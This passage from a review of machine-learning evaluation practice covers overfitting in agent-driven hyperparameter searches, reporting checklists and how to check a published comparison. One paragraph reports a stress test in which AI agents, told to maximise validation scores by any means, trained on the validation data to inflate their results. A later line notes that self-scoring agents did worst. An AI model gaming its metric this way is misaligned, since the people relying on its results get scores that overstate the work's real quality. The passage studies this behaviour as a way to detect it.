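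The experiments covered eight tasks, including image classification, language modelling and predictions from census data. An agent searched for up to several hundred rounds, reading an exact validation score in each round. Whenever the score improved, a second agent compressed the strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A third agent, with no access to the validation data or the original code, then rebuilt the model from the prompt and the training data.

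For 38 of 41 improvements, the rebuilt model's validation score was within 5% of the original's or better. The three failures were on the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10. With an empty prompt, the third agent only matched the first round of the search, so the gains depended on the prompts. One language model with about 30 non-default settings could be rebuilt from a prompt compressed to 16 tokens, but not to eight. Throughout the search, the original models also scored about the same on a separate holdout set as on the validation set.

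The evidence here comes mainly from the experiment, and the formal guarantee adds little. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are so many possible 32-token prompts that the formula allows a gap of about 19 points with 5,000 validation examples. The guarantee also applies only to the rebuilt model, not the original.

The second experiment gives a stronger guarantee. The researchers reran the searches with a one-bit version of the Ladder, so the agent learned only whether each model beat the best so far. On all eight tasks, it matched or slightly beat the agents that saw exact scores, with at most 50 models and seven improvements. On the five classification tasks, a sharper version of the formula bounded the gap between the final models' validation accuracy and their true accuracy at 1.0 to 2.5 points, depending on the task. The observed gaps between validation and holdout accuracy were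 at most 1.9 points. The exact scores apparently helped little, perhaps because the agent was mostly choosing between quite different strategies whose scores differed clearly.

To check that the compression test could fail, the researchers tried to cause overfitting. They gave agents the validation examples, told them to maximise the validation score by any means, and on some tasks shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. The agents began training on the validation data. For 38 of 102 improvements, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score, and in all 38 cases an agent working from a 128-token prompt failed to reproduce it. The test also gave a false positive in 6 of the other 64 cases.

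That makes it a useful check for anyone who doubts an agent's result. But training on the validation set is about the crudest form of overfitting, and the test may be worse at catching a search that has overfit by only half a point.

A short prompt works because the third agent already knows a great deal about machine learning, and some of that knowledge may come from the benchmarks being tested. The small differences between validation and holdout scores, which the researchers cite as reassurance, don't rule this out. For most of the tasks, both sets are halves of the same public evaluation data, so a language model that had memorised it would score too well on both. Testing on data collected after the model was trained would settle the question.

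Each of the eight tasks had one fixed split with at least 5,000 validation examples, and the main experiments hid the labels. Under these conditions, agents seem to overfit about as little as people did on Kaggle and ImageNet. The agents in the *CUA-SPEEDRUN* and Quran studies had far less data, and the worst MLE-bench results came from agents that scored themselves. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible, and the number of rounds seems to matter less than how the scoring works.

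### Many rounds or many examples

When each validation example takes substantial compute, such as several calls to a language model, a large hidden validation set limits how many candidates a search can test. Borthwick, Ash and Galczak (2026), in *RoboPhD*, compared three search loops with a budget of 1,500 evaluations, each a run of one candidate on one example. If every promising candidate has to run on 100 to 200 validation examples, the budget covers only about 7 to 13 of them. In the two loops that had a validation set, smaller sets gave better results than larger ones because they left more evaluations for testing other candidates.

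Their own loop has no validation set. In each round, three candidates compete on 20 examples drawn afresh from the training pool, and each candidate carries a chess-style rating from round to round. Twenty examples are so few that a candidate one percentage point more accurate than its rivals wins only about 45% of rounds, compared with 33% by chance. But the ratings combine evidence from about 21 rounds, and the search has no fixed set of examples to adapt to.

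This loop beat the other two on three of four benchmarks. A simpler version with two candidates per round did nearly as well, so the advantage probably came in large part from the loop's other features, such as letting the agent test and revise each new candidate before it competes.

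## Reporting a comparison and checking someone else's

A results table doesn't show how many configurations the researcher tried, or whether the reported run was typical or the luckiest of ten. Readers need this information to judge the comparison, but many authors don't report it.

### What to report

*Show Your Work*, by Dodge, Card and colleagues, ends with a reporting checklist that natural language processing (NLP) conferences later adapted. Zhang and Zhao based another on the mistakes in their own AutoML comparison. The list below combines the two with points from earlier sections, in the order a researcher does the work.

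1. The data splits and the number of examples in each. A reader needs the sizes to work out how small a gap the test set can resolve. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for the main NLP conferences, wants them even for well-known benchmarks. Camacho adds that authors should state anything the training and test data have in common, such as a laboratory or an instrument, because the score may not carry over to data from elsewhere.
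2. The search space and number of trials for each architecture, baselines included. Otherwise nobody can tell a better architecture from a longer search. Fregonara and colleagues also published where in each range the winning values fell, so readers can see whether a range was too narrow.
3. The compute each architecture actually used, which may differ from its budget. One extra column would have shown Orcetra's overruns. The total should include failed and preliminary runs, since someone repeating the work will have those too.
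4. The selection rule, the metric and the split it used. "We tuned the hyperparameters" describes validation tuning and test tuning equally well.
5. The number of seeds and how the researcher combined them. The mean of five runs and the best of five estimate different things. An error bar also needs a label saying which randomness it covers. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) is a good model: each seed redraws the data, the splits and the training randomness, and the paper reports that its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 90% of the time in simulations with 50 seeds.
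6. How often the researcher scored the test set, and whether any of those scores influenced a decision. Zhang and Zhao suggest tracing the test data through the search code to find out. Printing a validation score beside each test score helps too, because other people can then check their own copy of the model without using the test set.
7. Every task attempted, with a reason for each one left out. Otherwise the authors may have shown only the tasks they won.
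8. Paired differences with intervals. Separate error bars for A and B don't give the uncertainty of the gap between them. If the paper counts wins, it should also say what counts as a tie. Zhang and Zhao had counted any difference above one millionth as a win, on scores with a standard error nearer one hundredth, so noise decided the near-ties.

### Releasing the score of every configuration

The most useful addition to a reported comparison is a file with the validation and test scores of every configuration. In the first worked example, a table of winners would show only that B was ahead. Readers who have all six rows can also see that tuning on the test set reverses the order.

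With a longer random search, the same file lets a reader:

- select again by a different rule, to match the one an older paper used
- draw tuning curves, or compare ten random trials of each architecture when one had 50 and the other had ten
- check whether the best values lie at the edge of a range
- change the rule for combining tasks and see whether the order holds

None of this needs new training. A paired test needs each selected model's prediction for every test example in addition to the file of scores. A reader can't tell from the scores whether the researcher left out any runs.

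Records also need clear labels. Zhang and Zhao kept a later re-run of their regression datasets in the same folder as the original results, with no label showing which replaced the other. Their first analysis merged the two by dataset, which raised Orcetra's win rate from 57.1% to 61.2%. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) describes a stronger kind of record, in which the system stores a fingerprint of the agent's editable files before each trial. Anyone can then confirm from the released records that all five seeds started from identical files.

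### What authors report in practice

Dodge, Card and colleagues compared 50 randomly chosen papers with modelling experiments from EMNLP 2018, a large NLP conference, against their reporting checklist. No paper reported every item.

| Item | Papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Training, validation and test splits | 92% |
| Best hyperparameter values (at least some) | 74% |
| Code | 30% |
| Validation accuracy | 24% |
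| Computing hardware | 18% |
| Running time | 14% |
| Search strategy | 14% |
| Distribution of scores | 10% |
| Number of trials | 10% |
| Search ranges | 8% |

Most authors reported the winning configuration, and few described the search that found it.

Conferences then made checklists part of submission. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 checklists from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Eight of the ten items above had become more common since 2018, but the newer figures are authors' answers about their own papers, whereas researchers compiled the 2018 figures by reading the papers. Authors tend to overstate what they provide. At the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2019, 38.8% of submissions claimed to provide code, but the figure fell to 27.7% when reviewers checked. Reporting rates hardly changed between the four conferences. Papers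 with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, but those answering "yes" to everything were accepted less often than this trend predicted. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of those authors ticked every box without checking.

Current rules let papers omit information if they explain why. ACL Rolling Review rejects submissions without review if they systematically fail to say where the information is or why it is missing. NeurIPS rejects papers that have no checklist, but authors may answer "No" to a question if they give a reason. The NeurIPS instructions, as reprinted in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), give the example that error bars would take too much computation. *ToolSearcher* (2026) gives that reason in almost the same words. The reason may well be true, but readers still have no estimate of the noise in the results.

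Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, studied the published checklists of 3,214 papers from EMNLP 2025. In the main track, 44.9% of the explanations for a "No" were missing or at most ten words long, though a short reason can be a good one. Of the 1,809 main-track checklists, 281 contradicted themselves, for example by answering "No" to a general question and "Yes" to a question that depends on it. Only 50 had a contradiction in the section on experiments, and the explanations in that section were better than in the others. The study is therefore stronger evidence that authors fill in checklists carelessly than that they describe experiments carelessly.

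*An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 papers published from 2019 to 2023 for nine kinds of problem. It found 427 problems, and only one paper had none. Almost half the papers gave too little information for someone else to reproduce the work easily.

Full reporting wouldn't stop a dishonest author. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) points out that someone who invented the results can answer "yes" to every question on a reporting checklist. The paper calls for an independent service to sign a record of each run, including failed runs, so that readers can see how many there were. Authors could still do extra runs outside the service. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) reports that most studies of checklists measure the quality of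 reporting and not whether anyone could reproduce the findings, so it is also unclear how much checklists improve the results themselves.

### Warning signs in a published table

The most common sign of an unreliable comparison is probably a baseline score copied from an older paper. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one result was significantly worse than a result already published for the same method. In 38.5% of cases, substituting the better result closed at least half the method's gap to the best score on that dataset.

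These figures overstate the problem somewhat. The best of many published scores for a method is partly luck, and it may come from a different split or from tuning on the test set. A careful new run could easily fall below it. Ritzert also made no correction for the number of comparisons. Still, luck probably explains only part of such large gaps. A copied score also doesn't prove that the new architecture is no better. Tuning the baseline on the same split, with as many trials as the new architecture had, would show whether it is.

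Round default settings for the baselines only, such as a learning rate of 0.001 and dropout of 0.5 beside a new model with a learning rate of 0.00037, also suggest that nobody tuned the baselines. However, a search over a coarse grid produces round numbers too, and some defaults are close to the best values. Polynormer, for example, hardly improved when Luo and colleagues retrained it. A random search for the baseline shows whether it needed tuning. If the default is still among the best configurations, the original comparison stands.

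A gap may also be too small for the test set to detect, which makes the result inconclusive rather than a tie. More test examples or more seeds would help, depending on which source of noise is larger. Many small wins for the same method can together be real evidence, but only if the comparison isn't consistently biased towards that method. Orcetra originally beat FLAML 393 times to 91, with a p-value of about $10^{-45}$, yet most of that lead was an artifact.

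If authors report their best run without a mean, the result is probably better than a typical run's. The comparison may still be fair if every architecture had the same number of runs. Readers need the average result from retraining the selected configuration with new seeds. *Mars-Bench* (2025) did this for every combination of model, dataset and training strategy, using seven seeds after tuning.

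Missing tasks are harder to interpret. A model may have run out of memory, or the authors may have dropped a task because their model lost on it. The code sometimes contains settings for a task the paper never mentions, which shows that someone at least planned to run it. Running both architectures on the missing tasks would show whether those tasks change the result.

Finally, "validation" and "test" may be two names for the same examples. The example counts in the paper or the file names in its code often show this. The score may then be test-tuned, meaning that the hyperparameters were chosen on the test examples, or the benchmark may, like ImageNet, have no other labelled split to report on. Even test-tuned scores can rank architectures correctly if the authors tuned every architecture that way. To check the ranking, a researcher can hold out part of the training data, choose the configurations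 on that, and score the public split once.

A table with none of these signs can still be wrong. Orcetra's flaws showed up only in its code and logs.

### Checking one comparison

Suppose a paper introduces an architecture, New, and compares it with an established one, Old, on four of a benchmark's five tasks. New has the lower error on all four. The authors copied Old's errors from an earlier paper and released their own scores for every configuration of New.

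The table below gives New's lead in percentage points at each stage of a check. A negative number means that Old is ahead.

| Task | Test examples | As published | New selected by validation, mean of five seeds | Old retuned as well | 95% interval for the retuned lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.5 to 0.3 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −1.4 to 0.6 |
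| 4 | 5,000 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.3 to 0.7 |
| 5 | 5,000 | not reported | not reported | −1.0 | −1.5 to −0.5 |

The published table supports only the claim that New's reported models had lower errors than the figures in Old's paper. The test-set sizes weaken even that claim on tasks 3 and 4, leaving tasks 1 and 2 as its main support. Nobody has Old's individual predictions, so the reader has to treat the two scores as independent. On task 3, where Old's error was 20.0% and New's 18.4%, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, which is larger than the 1.6-point lead. On task 4, the lead is just under two standard errors.

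The reader then compares the hyperparameter searches. New was tuned over 50 configurations, while Old's paper gives a single set of round default values. The strongest claim the results support is now that New after 50 trials beats Old at its defaults on tasks 1 and 2. New reportedly takes twice as long to train, so Old could have had 100 trials in the same time.

For each task, the released file contains validation and test errors for 250 models (50 configurations with five seeds each), and the paper reported the lowest test error among them. Without training any models, a reader can instead pick the configuration with the lowest average validation error and take the mean test error of its five runs. New's lead over Old's published score then shrinks most on task 3, from 1.6 points to 0.4, because task 3 has the smallest test set and its test errors are the most affected by chance. New remains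 clearly ahead only on task 1.

The next checks require compute. The reader tunes Old with 50 trials of five seeds each, over hyperparameter ranges that suit it, and selects by the same rule. Old improves on all four tasks and moves slightly ahead on two. The reader also trains both architectures on the missing fifth task, where Old wins by one point.

With predictions from both architectures, the reader can compute paired differences. The intervals in the table are based on the same noise assumptions as the earlier planning example. They account for variation from new test examples and new seeds, but not from a second search, which might select other configurations.

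After 50 trials each, New is better on task 1 and Old is better on task 5, and both results hold after correcting for testing five tasks. On task 2 the architectures are equivalent to within half a point. The results are inconclusive on tasks 3 and 4, and resolving task 3 would require a much larger test set. Averaged over the five tasks, Old is ahead by 0.1 points, so the paper's four wins out of four are no reason to call New better in general. Someone whose data resemble task 1 still has a reason to choose New, if they can accept the longer training time.
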